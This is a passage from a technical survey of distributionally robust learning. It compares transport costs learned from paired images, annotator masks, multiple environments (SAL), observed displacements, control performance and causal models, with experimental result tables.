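where $f_\beta(x_i)$ is the prediction for image $i$, $\bar f_j$ is the average prediction in group $j$, and $\rho$ is the weight of the penalty. Predictions may differ between people but should agree across photographs of one person.

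The link to transport lies in the way Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen measure the distance between two style distributions. Within each group, they use a transport distance with the squared Mahalanobis cost

$$(u-u')^\top\Sigma_j^{-1}(u-u'),$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are style values and $\Sigma_j$ is the covariance of style in group $j$. They then average the distance over groups. Style features that vary a lot between images of one object are cheap to change, and those that hardly vary are expensive.

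This choice makes the penalty computable without knowing what the style features are. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to style. By the dual formula for Mahalanobis costs, a small shift with budget $\delta$ in one group raises the loss by about $\sqrt\delta\,\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma_j g}$. The term $g^\top\Sigma_j g$ is approximately the variance of the loss within the group, which can be calculated from the losses alone. With the same budget in every group, the penalty is $\sqrt\delta$ times the average within-group standard deviation of the loss. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen state a theorem with this penalty and caution that it describes only small shifts. In most experiments they penalize the variance of the prediction, as in the formula above, after finding no significant difference between the versions on one dataset.

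Their experiments do include shifts. In each, a style feature predicts the class in training, and a second test set reverses or breaks that relation. The entries are error rates in percent.

| Classes and style feature | ERM, same relation | Penalty, same relation | ERM, changed relation | Penalty, changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none, image quality | 2 | 13 | 65 | 28 |
| Adult or child stick figures, movement | 3 | 4 | 41 | 9 |
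| Man or woman, glasses | 2 | 6 | 39 | 24 |
| Horse or elephant, color | 24 | 30 | 52 | 30 |

The stick-figure result needed only 50 paired observations among 20,000 images. In the image-quality experiment, the pairs were photographs of the same person wearing glasses, which differ in many ways besides quality. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead paired each of 5,000 photographs with a copy of itself at a different quality, the error after the reversal fell from 28% to 13%. Adding the copies to the training data without the penalty made no noticeable difference, because low quality was still associated with glasses.

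In the man-or-woman task, penalizing variation among all images of one class, rather than among images of the same person, gave no improvement on the reversed test set. When all the grouped images showed men, the error was 36% instead of 24%. The method can only identify a style feature that varies within the pairs. If each person's photographs all came from one camera, it would treat the camera's traces as part of the person.

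### Features that annotators mark as irrelevant

Annotators can also mark the irrelevant parts of each image. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, represent the marks as a mask $m_i$, which is 1 for irrelevant pixels of image $i$ and 0 elsewhere. They minimize the average of

$$\ell(\beta;x_i,y_i)+\alpha\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le r}\ell(\beta;\,x_i+\Delta\odot m_i,\,y_i),$$

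where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\alpha$ weights the second term. In transport terms, marked pixels can change by up to $r$ for free, and every other change has infinite cost. The cost depends on the starting image because the mask does, and each image has its own limit in place of a shared budget.

An older approach penalizes the input gradient on the marked features. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced it, using expert annotations to mark the features. The two methods are nearly equivalent for small perturbations but not for large ones. Suppose a spurious feature $V$ is always 1 or −1 in training, and a network's output is flat near both values but jumps at 0. The gradient penalty is zero at every training point, yet changing $V$ from 1 to −1 reverses the prediction, which a search with $r=2$ can find.

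Heo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by analyzing Gaussian processes, a family of flexible regression models. Gradient penalties control a function away from the training points only if the function is very smooth, and forcing it to be smooth also weakens its response to relevant features. Their experiments compare accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Training method | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
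|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case perturbation | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

In the digit images, one half of the picture is a decoy that reveals the label in training and indicates a wrong label in testing. In the leaf test images, a constant color replaces the background. For the lesions, half of the benign training images contain a colored patch, and the groups separate images with the patch from those without it. The difference between the two single methods on lesions is within the variation across the three runs.

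The increase from about 50% to 96% on the decoy images comes from combining methods with opposite weaknesses. The gradient penalty made the network insensitive to the decoy but also less sensitive to the digit. Worst-case training kept the network sensitive to the digit but did not fully suppress its response to the decoy, whose many pixels all reveal the label.

Heo and colleagues use a linear problem to show why having many irrelevant features is difficult. $D$ irrelevant features each equal the target, and one relevant feature equals it up to noise with variance $1/K$. Training with random unit-variance noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, that is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 for 90, because the added noise averages out across the irrelevant features. An exact worst-case search would not have this weakness in a linear model,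 because it can move all the irrelevant features in the harmful direction at once. The damage then depends on the sum of their absolute weights, however the model spreads them. Networks lack this protection when gradient ascent fails to find the worst case.

Because of that failure, a network can keep using a named feature. Heo and colleagues tested this by painting over the patches in benign lesion images with their average color. Accuracy on these images dropped from 99% to 62% for networks trained with gradient ascent. The drop was smaller, from 98.5% to 82%, with interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs over all permitted changes. Both drops varied by about 17 points between runs, and interval bound propagation works poorly for large networks.

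### Features that nobody named

Naming one spurious feature can increase a model's dependence on another. Suppose two clinics each contribute a score, $V_1=Y+\eta_1$ and $V_2=Y+\eta_2$, with separate unit-variance noise. ERM gives $S$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ a weight of 1/3 each. If somebody names only $V_1$ and the learner drops it, the weights on $S$ and $V_2$ rise to 1/2 each. If only the second clinic then reverses its scoring, the error is 3.50, compared with 1.67 if no feature had been named. If both clinics reverse their scoring, naming $V_1$ reduces the error from 4.78 to 3.50. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which mitigating one shortcut likewise increased reliance on others.

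Yurochkin and Sun tested an incomplete list on toxic comment detection. The classifier was meant to ignore 50 words, many of them for social identities such as "gay" or "straight", but each training run used only a random 25 of them to build the fair metric. The share of test comments whose classification stayed the same under all 50 words was 62% for ERM, 73% for SenSR and 77% for SenSeI, so some protection carried over to words missing from the list. Even with SenSeI, nearly a quarter of the comments changed class under at least one word. In a second task, predicting occupations from short biographies, the only changes were swaps of male and female pronouns, and training covered all of them. SenSR and SenSeI both gave consistent predictions for about 98% of the biographies, compared with 94% for ERM, with no loss of accuracy.

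Masks can also be incomplete. The lesion masks cover only the colored patches, and Heo and colleagues note that the dataset has other spurious correlations with no mask. Worst-group accuracy still improved, but they leave the effect of incomplete annotation to future work.

A list can also cover a concept in one form and miss it in another. Mukherjee and colleagues built a fair metric from 1,200 baby names and checked it on ten known associations in word embeddings. Three are harmless, such as flowers with pleasant words, and the metric kept them. The other seven reflect social bias, and the metric removed five of them, including some that don't involve names. It did not remove the association of mathematics with male words and the arts with female words, although names carry much information about gender. They suggest adding gendered words to the list, but this remedy was available only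 because an existing test had exposed the association.

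## Costs learned from several environments and observed shifts (2020–2026)

Data from several environments can reveal a spurious feature that nobody had identified beforehand, because its relation to the target differs between environments. Liu and colleagues, who built the regression problem in which an isotropic cost shrank both coefficients, used such data to learn the transport cost. Their method, Stable Adversarial Learning (SAL), requires an environment label for each training point but no list of suspect features.

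### Letting the environments set the cost

SAL assumes that the features split into a stable part $S$ and a spurious part $V$, and that in every environment $e$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid S^e=s,\,V^e=v]=\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid S^e=s]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s].$$

In words, $S$ predicts $Y$ in the same way everywhere, and $V$ adds nothing once $S$ is known. The method has to find out for itself which features belong to which part. With labels held fixed, the cost that it learns is

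$$\|w\odot(x-x')\|_2^2=\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-x'_j)^2.$$

The smallest of the weights $w_j$ is 1. Training starts from an isotropic cost, with all weights at 1, and raises the transport cost of shifting some features relative to others. In the earlier notation, $\Lambda_{jj}=w_j^2$.

For given weights, robust training on the pooled data produces a model with coefficients $\beta(w)$. SAL judges the weights by this model's ordinary loss $L^e$ in each of the $E$ training environments:

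$$R(w)=\frac1E\sum_{e}L^e(\beta(w))+\mu\,\max_{e,e'}\big(L^{e}(\beta(w))-L^{e'}(\beta(w))\big).$$

The first term is the average loss over environments, each weighted equally regardless of how many points it has. The second is the largest gap in loss between two environments, multiplied by a constant $\mu$ that the user chooses. SAL searches for weights that make $R$ small.

In the toxin example, suppose clinic 1 supplies 90% of the records and scores patients by $V=Y+\eta$, while clinic 2 supplies the other 10% and uses the opposite convention, $V=-Y+\eta$. Training on the pooled records, with a radius of 1 for the robust models, gives these squared errors.

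| Training method | Coefficient on $S$ | Coefficient on $V$ | Error, clinic 1 | Error, clinic 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 2.28 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| Isotropic cost | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.57 | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Infinite cost on $S$, 1 on $V$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Infinite cost on $V$, 1 on $S$ | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 4.99 | 2.85 | 4.27 |

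Both the average and the gap are smallest when $S$ has the infinite cost, so $R$ identifies the right weights for any value of $\mu$.

This result depends entirely on clinic 2 scoring patients differently. If both clinics used $V=Y+\eta$, the gap would be zero in every row, and the choice of cost would depend on the average loss. That loss would be 0.67 with the infinite cost on $V$ and 1.00 with the infinite cost on $S$, so minimizing $R$ would protect the score $V$ and discard the cause $S$. SAL needs training environments in which the spurious relation differs, so adding more clinics with the first convention would not help.

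Some of the benefit in this example does not require a learned cost. If ERM weighted the two clinics equally, the positive and negative relations would cancel, and ERM too would give $S$ a coefficient of 1 and $V$ a coefficient of 0. In several experiments, Liu and colleagues deliberately use unbalanced training data, with up to 97.5% of the points from one environment, and pool them for ERM and the isotropic method. They do not test ERM with equally weighted environments, so it is unclear how much of SAL's advantage in those experiments comes from the transport cost and how much from the weight that $R$ gives to the small environment.

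### How SAL updates the weights

Training a new model for every candidate $w$ would be slow, so SAL alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. It updates the model on perturbed data, using the Lagrangian relaxation of Sinha and colleagues with its fixed multiplier $\lambda$. After several updates, it takes a few gradient steps on $w$, moves any weights outside the permitted range back into it, and returns to updating the model.

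The weights influence $R$ only through the perturbed data $\tilde X$ and the coefficients trained on them. The gradient is therefore a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\beta}\ \frac{\partial\beta}{\partial\tilde X}\ \frac{\partial\tilde X}{\partial w}.$$

The first factor is easy to compute. The second describes how the perturbed data steered the model's updates, and the third how the weights steered the perturbations. SAL approximates both by adding up contributions from the individual steps. For the third factor, the sum is

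$$\frac{\partial\tilde X}{\partial w}\approx-2\epsilon\lambda\sum_t\mathrm{Diag}(\tilde X^t-X),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\tilde X^t$ the perturbed data after $t$ steps. A higher weight pulls a feature back toward its original value, and the pull is stronger the farther the feature has moved. The sums ignore the fact that each step starts from a point that already depended on the weights.

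The formula also matches the cost $\sum_j w_j(x_j-x'_j)^2$, but the cost as defined squares $w_j$, so each component needs another factor of $2w_j$. Omitting this positive factor changes how fast each weight moves but not its direction.

In *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training*, a longer version of the paper, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) compared the approximate gradient with 1,000 random directions at the same step size. The approximate gradient changed $R$ more favorably than 99.4% of them. This test is fairly lenient because, with ten weights and small steps, a direction about 45 degrees from the true gradient would do equally well.

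### Simulations

On the small regression problem, SAL had the lowest and steadiest error at a radius of 20. As the radius grew, the coefficient on $V$ fell gradually while the coefficient on $S$ hardly changed.

Most of the weight on $V$ in this problem comes from using a linear model. Such a model cannot fit the $S^2$ term in the target, so it relies on $V$, which carries information about that term. If the noise levels given in the longer paper are variances, least squares in the main training environment, where $V=Y+\varepsilon$, would give $V$ a coefficient of about 0.38. A model that could fit the $S^2$ term would give $V$ a coefficient of only about 0.09.

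The remaining 0.09 conflicts with SAL's assumption because $V$ still helps once $S$ is known, as in the toxin example. SAL can evidently work even when this assumption fails.

A second set of simulations does satisfy the assumption. The spurious feature $V$ is initially independent of the stable features $S$, but a selection rule then keeps mainly points where $V$ is close to the value of $Y$ predicted from $S$, or to its negative. A parameter $r$ sets the strength and sign of the resulting correlation. Liu and colleagues drew 95% of 2,000 training points from an environment with a positive $r$ and 5% from one with $r=-1.1$, then tested on ten environments with $r$ between −3 and 3. With $r=2$ in the main training environment, the mean error was 0.572 for ERM, 0.532 for the isotropic cost and 0.452 for SAL.

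The comparison also includes Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes a model if rescaling its predictions would improve them in any single environment. IRM had a mean error of 0.477 and slightly less variation between environments than SAL. Both differences between the methods were larger with three spurious features instead of one. SAL's mean error was then 0.411, against 0.458 for IRM, but IRM's errors varied about half as much.

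Liu and colleagues turned this simulation into a classification task to show what happens to a model's confidence, the average probability it assigns to the class it predicts. The entries are percentages.

| Radius | Isotropic cost, accuracy | Isotropic cost, confidence | SAL, accuracy | SAL, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76.5 | 70.2 | 79.9 | 75.9 |
| 0.1 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 81.2 | 78.5 |
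| 1 | 37.7 | 52.9 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| 10 | 36.1 | 50.4 | 82.4 | 81.7 |

They interpret the isotropic results at large radii as random guessing. A confidence near 50% fits that reading, but an accuracy of 36% does not, since guessing would be right about half the time. The classifier still seems to follow the spurious feature, but with probabilities close to one half. The isotropic penalty also reduced the weight on the cause more than the weight on the score in the two-feature example.

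The third simulation generates $V$ from $Y$ and gradually weakens the relation by increasing the noise in $V$. The noise has a standard deviation between 0.2 and 1 in the three training environments and between 3 and 15 in the seven test environments. The table gives average prediction errors for five stable and five spurious features.

| Method | Training, least noise | Training, most noise | Nearest test environment | Middle test environment | Farthest test environment |
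|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.341 | 0.461 | 0.703 | 0.824 |
| Isotropic cost | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.983 | 1.165 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.444 | 0.504 |
| SAL | 0.324 | 0.331 | 0.357 | 0.425 | 0.458 |

SAL loses some accuracy where $V$ is most reliable but regains it where $V$ is nearly useless. IRM is slightly better in the nearest test environment. Ordinary shrinkage does not help. In the farthest environment, ridge regression has an error of 0.879 and the lasso 0.843, both above ERM's 0.824.

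SAL did not remove the spurious features completely. The stable features have the same average in all the test environments, so the rise in its error from 0.357 to 0.458 must come mainly from the growing noise in $V$, which raises the error only if the model still uses $V$. Finite weights on $S$ would have this effect. With nine stable features and one spurious one, the leftover dependence almost disappeared. SAL's error stayed between 0.284 and 0.294 in all ten environments, while IRM's reached 0.394 and ERM's reached 0.580 in the farthest one.

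### Houses, incomes and colored digits

Liu and colleagues tested SAL on real house sales in King County, in the United States, treating the period in which each house was built as its environment. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1919 and predicted the prices of houses built up to 2015 from 17 features. SAL had the lowest average error, and its error varied least across the six periods. It did worse than IRM and the isotropic method in the two earliest periods, which resemble the training data, but had the lowest error of the four methods from the third period on. ERM got worse from the fourth period on, and IRM got worse in the last two.

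The second dataset was Adult, the income data on which Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR. Liu and colleagues divided it into ten environments by demographic attributes and trained on 693 people from one environment and 200 from another. SAL misclassified the fewest people in the eight environments left out of training, and did slightly worse than other methods in the first training environment. Both experiments show that SAL's predictions held up better in new populations. They don't show that SAL found the right weights, because neither experiment identifies which features should count as spurious. In the housing data, the build period may also change the distribution of stable features, such as floor area, along with the relations between features and price.

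The image experiment was much less successful. Each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green, and the task is to predict a binary label that depends on the digit, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. Color agrees closely with the label in 20,000 training images, less closely in another 500, and has the opposite relation in the 10,000 test images. Test accuracy was 8.5% for ERM, 48% for the isotropic method, 51% for IRM and 57% for SAL, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because of the flipped labels, a model that classified every digit correctly and ignored color would score about 80%.

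SAL gained only seven points over chance, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much the ten runs varied. A convolutional network first turned each image into 128 numbers, and SAL assigned a weight to each. Nothing ensures that these numbers separate color from shape. If all of them mix the two, no set of weights can give changes in color a low transport cost and changes in shape a high one. Liu and colleagues say that their method is for raw features and leave combining it with learned representations to future work. The longer version of the paper does not include the colored digits.

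### What the theorems establish

Liu and colleagues prove that SAL's ambiguity set is smaller than the isotropic set with the same radius, and they present this as evidence that SAL's set is more practical. The proof relies on every weight being at least 1, which means that no change costs less under SAL's cost than under the isotropic cost. Any distribution within a distance of $\delta$ under SAL's cost is therefore also within $\delta$ under the isotropic cost. If some weight is above 1, then under mild conditions the isotropic set contains at least one distribution that SAL's set excludes.

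The argument does not depend on the assumption about stable and spurious features. It applies to the table of the two clinics whichever feature has the high cost, including the row in which the model discards the cause and has an error of 4.99 at clinic 2. A smaller set is an improvement only if deployment will not produce the excluded distributions. The comparison also requires equal radii, but SAL's algorithm fixes $\lambda$, so the radius varies with the weights and the model.

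The longer paper adds a theorem, for linear models, about which features the criterion protects. It assumes that using $V$ lowers the best achievable loss by at most $d_S in every environment, and that every linear model using $V$ has a gap of more than a fixed $d_V$ between two environments. If $\mu$ is larger than $d_S/d_V$, the best model under the criterion does not use $V$. The theorem also shows that robust training approaches this model if the radius grows without limit and the weights on $S$ grow faster than the radius.

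The second condition cannot hold in the form required for the argument. A model with a tiny coefficient on $V$ has almost the same losses as a model without $V$. If every model with a nonzero coefficient had a gap above $d_V$, the model without $V$ would also have a gap of at least $d_V$, so dropping the feature would gain nothing.

A large coefficient on $V$ does not have to produce a gap either. Suppose one clinic scores patients by $V=Y+\eta$ and another by $V=0.8Y+\eta$. A model with coefficients of 1 on exposure and 0.56 on the score has an error of 0.81 at both clinics, while the causal predictor has an error of 1 at both. Both gaps are zero, so the criterion ranks the model that uses the score higher, however large $\mu$ is. At a third clinic with the opposite convention, $V=-Y+\eta$, that model's error would be 3.04. SAL searches over transport costs, not coefficients, so it may never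 reach this model. But equal errors in two similar environments are weak evidence that a model ignores the spurious feature.

Unequal errors can also mislead. If illness is harder to predict at one clinic, with a noise variance of 3 instead of 1, the causal predictor has errors of 1 and 3. The criterion then penalizes it for a gap of 2 that no spurious feature caused.

### Making observed movement cheap

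A more direct approach is to observe how data points move and lower the transport cost in those directions. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, do this with a few paired observations, each giving the same object's features before and after a shift. They aim to match points in an old dataset to points in a new one when only a few pairs are known, rather than to train robust models.

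From the pairs $(\tilde x_n,\tilde y_n)$, where both entries are feature vectors, they compute the matrix

$$\Sigma=\sum_n\tilde\gamma_n(\tilde x_n-\tilde y_n)(\tilde x_n-\tilde y_n)^\top,$$

in which $\tilde\gamma_n$ is the weight of pair $n$. The new transport cost is

$$c(x,x')=(x-x')^\top(I+\eta\Sigma)^{-1}(x-x').$$

The constant $\eta$ is a guidance strength, unrelated to the noise in the clinics' scores. The cost of moving along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$ is divided by $1+\eta\sigma$. Directions in which no pair moved keep their Euclidean cost. A kernel version measures displacements after a nonlinear transformation of the features, which handles movement whose direction varies across the feature space.

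SAL raises costs above the isotropic level and this method lowers them, so at equal radius SAL's ambiguity set is smaller than the isotropic set and this method's is larger. The ratio of the costs matters more for robust learning. Suppose both clinics score the same patients by opposite conventions. The two records of a patient differ only in $V$, so $\Sigma$ has a single nonzero entry. At the guidance strength that Naumann and colleagues use for sensor data, changing $V$ then has 1/101 of the cost of changing $S$. With the radius scaled to match, this is almost the same problem as the earlier one with costs of 100 and 1, which left a small coefficient on the score.

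The known pairs help to recover how points moved. One test used air-quality measurements from an Italian city, treating readings taken hours apart on the same days as the old and new datasets. With five known pairs, the average error in predicting a point's new position fell from 0.44 to 0.20 for a one-hour shift and from 1.36 to 1.18 for a six-hour shift. Data on energy use in a building gave proportionally larger improvements, from 0.25 to 0.06 and from 1.82 to 1.26. Shuffling the pairs at random removed most of the benefit. In a third test, the routes of four tracked birds were enough to replace implausible east–west matches among 2,266 other observations with mostly north–south ones, as expected in autumn.

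The method's most relevant test for spurious features is an experiment on domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on labelled data has to work on shifted, unlabelled data. The data form two interleaved half-moons, one per class, and the shift rotates them by up to 90 degrees. Euclidean transport tends to match points with the nearer moon, even when it belongs to the other class. With 40 known pairs and a kernel, the reshaped cost recovered the rotation almost perfectly, and classifiers trained on the transported points had the lowest errors at the most difficult angles.

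$\Sigma$ does not record whether the target moved too. Suppose a clinic examines the same patients in winter and summer, and their exposure to the toxin changes in between. Illness follows exposure, and the score follows illness, so $S$, $Y$ and $V$ all change by the same amount. This movement is harmless, because the errors of ERM and of the causal predictor are the same in both seasons. But a transport cost learned from these pairs is low for equal changes in $S$ and $V$. If robust training then holds the labels fixed, it penalizes the sum of the two coefficients. In the extreme case where the sum must be zero, the best model has coefficients of −0.5 on exposure and 0.5 on the score, which reverses the sign of the toxin's effect and gives an error of 1.5 instead of ERM's 0.5.

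SAL would not penalize this movement, because its criterion compares losses, and a model whose coefficients add up to 1 has the same loss in winter and summer. Displacements could serve the same purpose if one kept only pairs with the same outcome, such as one patient's records from two clinics. Naumann and colleagues do not use outcomes this way because they do not need them to match points.

For biological data, Naumann and colleagues suggest assigning low transport costs to biologically meaningful changes, so that transport matches samples along those changes and not along artifacts of laboratory processing. A robust classifier would need the reverse, with low costs for artifacts and high costs for biological changes. Naumann and colleagues also warn that unrepresentative displacements can mislead the method. In robust learning, a kind of shift that is missing from the pairs would still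 have a high cost.

### Learning the metric from performance on the task

Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, choose the transport cost that leads to the best performance on the final task, without using environments or displacements. Their task is controlling a system, such as a warehouse's stock, under random disturbances. An inner problem finds a controller that is robust for a given metric $\|\Lambda(z-z')\|$, where $z$ is a sequence of disturbances. An outer problem adjusts $\Lambda$ to lower the average operating cost over many starting states.

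Adjusting the metric to improve performance could produce a Wasserstein set that excludes the true distribution. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues scale the radius with the metric. Let $\epsilon$ be a radius at which the ordinary Wasserstein set contains the true distribution with high probability. They use the radius $\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon$, where $\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$. Distances grow by at most this factor under the new metric, so the new set contains the ordinary one. The guarantee therefore holds for every $\Lambda$ simultaneously, including one learned from data.

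The same rule would defeat the purpose of protecting a stable feature. Let $\Lambda$ be diagonal, with 10 for $S$ and 1 for $V$. The radius becomes $10\epsilon$. In a linear model with an unsquared cost, the dual penalty divides each coefficient by its entry in $\Lambda$ and multiplies the result by the radius:

$$10\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\beta_S^2}{100}+\beta_V^2}=\epsilon\,\sqrt{\beta_S^2+100\,\beta_V^2}.$$

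The penalty weights the coefficient on $S$ the same as under an isotropic cost of radius $\epsilon$, and weights only the coefficient on $V$ more heavily. With an infinite cost on $S$, no finite radius satisfies the rule, because a sample of exposures never matches the population exactly, and a set that holds the sampled exposures fixed therefore excludes the population. SAL's smaller set gives up this coverage to spare the stable features.

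The learned metric gives large gains in control. In a simulated linear system with ten recorded disturbance sequences, the average operating cost fell from 862.8 with the isotropic metric to 46.2 with the learned one, and the rate of safety violations stayed at about 8%. In an inventory problem, the average cost fell from 808 to 398. Training the metric on a single starting state gave smaller gains, with average costs of 84.9 and 550, respectively.

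Wu and colleagues draw the test disturbances from the same distribution as the training disturbances, so their results show that the shape of the set can make a robust controller less cautious when that distribution has not changed. As with the loss-aware method of Ohnemus and colleagues, good performance on unchanged data is not evidence that a feature will stay reliable. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) proposes letting the metric vary with current conditions as well, but uses a fixed Euclidean metric in the experiments.

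Like the controller of Wu and colleagues, SAL has an inner robust problem and an outer problem that adjusts the cost. SAL is the only one of these methods that can distinguish harmful movements from harmless ones, because its outer problem measures losses in several labelled environments. It can do so only for relations that already differ across the training environments. If a score means the same thing at every clinic in the sample, SAL treats it as stable, even if the next clinic will define it differently.

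## Costs derived from a causal model (2023–2025)

SAL gives each feature its own weight, so it assigns a cost to changing one feature as if the others stayed fixed. That is wrong when one feature causes another. The hospital's triage index $U=V+\xi$ moves whenever the clinic's score $V$ moves. An infinite cost on $U$ and a low cost on $V` therefore describe a shift that cannot happen, in which $V$ moves and $U$ does not. This is why the learner in the earlier example kept relying on the index. A transport cost can instead be derived from a causal model of the features, which specifies which changes go together.

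### Gender, education and income

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, illustrate the defect with gender $G$ (1 for men, 0 for women), education $E$ and income $I$. They compare a model in which the three are independent with a causal one:

$$E=G+\nu_E,\qquad I=G+2E+\nu_I.$$

The noise variables $\nu_E$ and $\nu_I$ represent a person's talent for study and for earning. The distance between two people is the difference in education plus the difference in income, and people less than 0.1 apart count as similar.

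Suppose a man with $E=1$ and $I=1$ has his talent for study increased by 0.05. In the independent model, only his education changes, so he moves a distance of 0.05 and still counts as similar to his former self. In the causal model, the same increase also raises his income by 0.1, so he moves a distance of 0.15 and no longer counts as similar.

If we switch his gender but keep his talents the same, the distance is 0 in the independent model. In the causal model, the corresponding woman has $E=0$ and $I=-2$, at a distance of 4. A cost that ignores only the gender column would treat these two people as very different.

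### Setting the cost on the noise

Measuring distance between the noise variables fixes this. Solving the equations for the noise gives $\nu_E=E-G$ and $\nu_I=I-G-2E$, and the cost becomes $|\Delta\nu_E|+|\Delta\nu_I|$. Raising the talent for study by 0.05 now costs 0.05 in both models, and switching gender costs nothing. Raising recorded education by 0.05 without changing income cost 0.05 before. In the causal model it costs 0.15, because $\nu_I$ has to fall by 0.1 to cancel education's usual effect on income.

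In general, let $g$ be the map that leaves sensitive attributes as they are and replaces every other feature with its noise. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2023) calls the result the semi-latent space. Because the noise variables are independent, a user can choose a distance for each one separately and then combine them. With $P$ selecting the non-sensitive part, the cost is based on

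$$d(x,x')=\big\|P\,g(x)-P\,g(x')\big\|.$$

Ehyaei and colleagues extend the definition of a *causally fair dissimilarity function* in *Causal Fair Metric* (2023), requiring two properties. First, the distance is zero between a person and their *twin*, the same person with a different value of the sensitive attribute and all the changes it causes. Second, a small enough intervention on the other features always gives a small distance. For models with additive noise, they prove that every function of the form above has both properties if the distance on the noise is continuous at zero. Conversely, every function that has both properties and satisfies the triangle inequality depends only on the non-sensitive noise.

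### Exact penalties for linear models

If the causal equations are linear, the features are a matrix $M$ times the noise, and a squared cost on the noise is a Mahalanobis cost on the features. Its off-diagonal entries come from the causal arrows. If changing noise variable $j$ costs $D_j$ per squared unit, the dual penalty is

$$\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\frac{(M^\top\beta)_j^2}{D_j}}.$$

The entry $(M^\top\beta)_j$ is the total change in the prediction when noise $j$ rises by one unit and every downstream feature follows. In the income example with unit costs, the penalty is

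$$\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{(\beta_E+2\beta_I)^2+\beta_I^2}.$$

A model that uses only income, with a coefficient of 1, has a penalty of $\sqrt{5\delta}$, while one that uses only education has a penalty of $\sqrt\delta$. The income penalty is larger because the adversary can change income in two ways.

The sensitive attribute is handled separately because changing it has zero transport cost. With squared loss, Ehyaei and colleagues replace each person's squared error with the largest squared error among their twins, then apply the usual formula with the penalty above to obtain the worst case. If the attribute has an unbounded range, the worst case is finite only when the attribute's total effect on the prediction is zero, which here means $\beta_G+\beta_E+3\beta_I=0$.

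Deleting the gender column does not achieve this, because a model that uses income alone gives twins predictions that differ by 3. Adding gender with a coefficient of −3 removes the difference, so the model needs the sensitive attribute to cancel that attribute's indirect effects. SenSR also gave some directions zero transport cost, but it found them by regression or from comparable examples, whereas here they follow from the causal equations.

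The formula also fixes the problem in the triage example. Changes to exposure $S$ and to the index's own noise $\xi$ are given infinite cost, and changes to the noise in the score are given unit cost. The adversary can then move $V$ only if $U$ moves by the same amount, and the penalty is $\sqrt\delta\,|\beta_V+\beta_U|$. When $\delta\ge 1$, the learner gives $S$ a weight of 1 and drops both the score and the index. Its error stays at 1 when the clinic reverses its scoring, compared with 2.44 under the feature-by-feature cost.

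### The first-order penalty for nonlinear models

For nonlinear equations and losses, Ehyaei and colleagues replace the input gradient with a causal gradient, $\nabla_\nu\ell$. It measures how fast the loss changes when a noise variable shifts and the shift passes through the equations to the downstream features. Under a squared cost, their approximation is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\max_a\ell\big(x_i^{(a)}\big)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i\max_a\big\|\nabla_\nu\ell\big(x_i^{(a)}\big)\big\|_*^2},$$

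where $x_i^{(a)}$ is person $i$'s twin with sensitive attribute $a$. The theorem requires a bounded noise space and twice differentiable equations and losses, and it puts the error at order $\delta$.

The second maximum makes the formula too large in some cases, because it may pick a twin whose loss is low. Suppose every person in the data has a loss that stays at 1 under small changes, and a twin with a loss of 0 and a constant slope of 5. At $\delta=0.01$ the formula gives 1.5. The true worst case is only 1.0625, which the adversary reaches by switching 6.25% of the people to their twins and moving them a distance of 0.4. Here the formula is only an upper bound, and its error is of the same order as the penalty.

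### Fairness experiments

Ehyaei and colleagues trained logistic regressions on Adult, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and synthetic data, with 100 random seeds each. They fitted linear causal equations to the two real datasets and treated sex as the sensitive attribute. The unfair share is the percentage of people for whom somebody within a causal distance of 0.05 receives a different prediction.

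| Training method | Adult: accuracy / unfair | COMPAS: accuracy / unfair | Synthetic: accuracy / unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79 / 5 | 68 / 26 | 69 / 40 |
| Adversarial training without a causal model | 79 / 6 | 67 / 20 | 67 / 20 |
| Causal cost | 73 / 4 | 66 / 5 | 66 / 4 |

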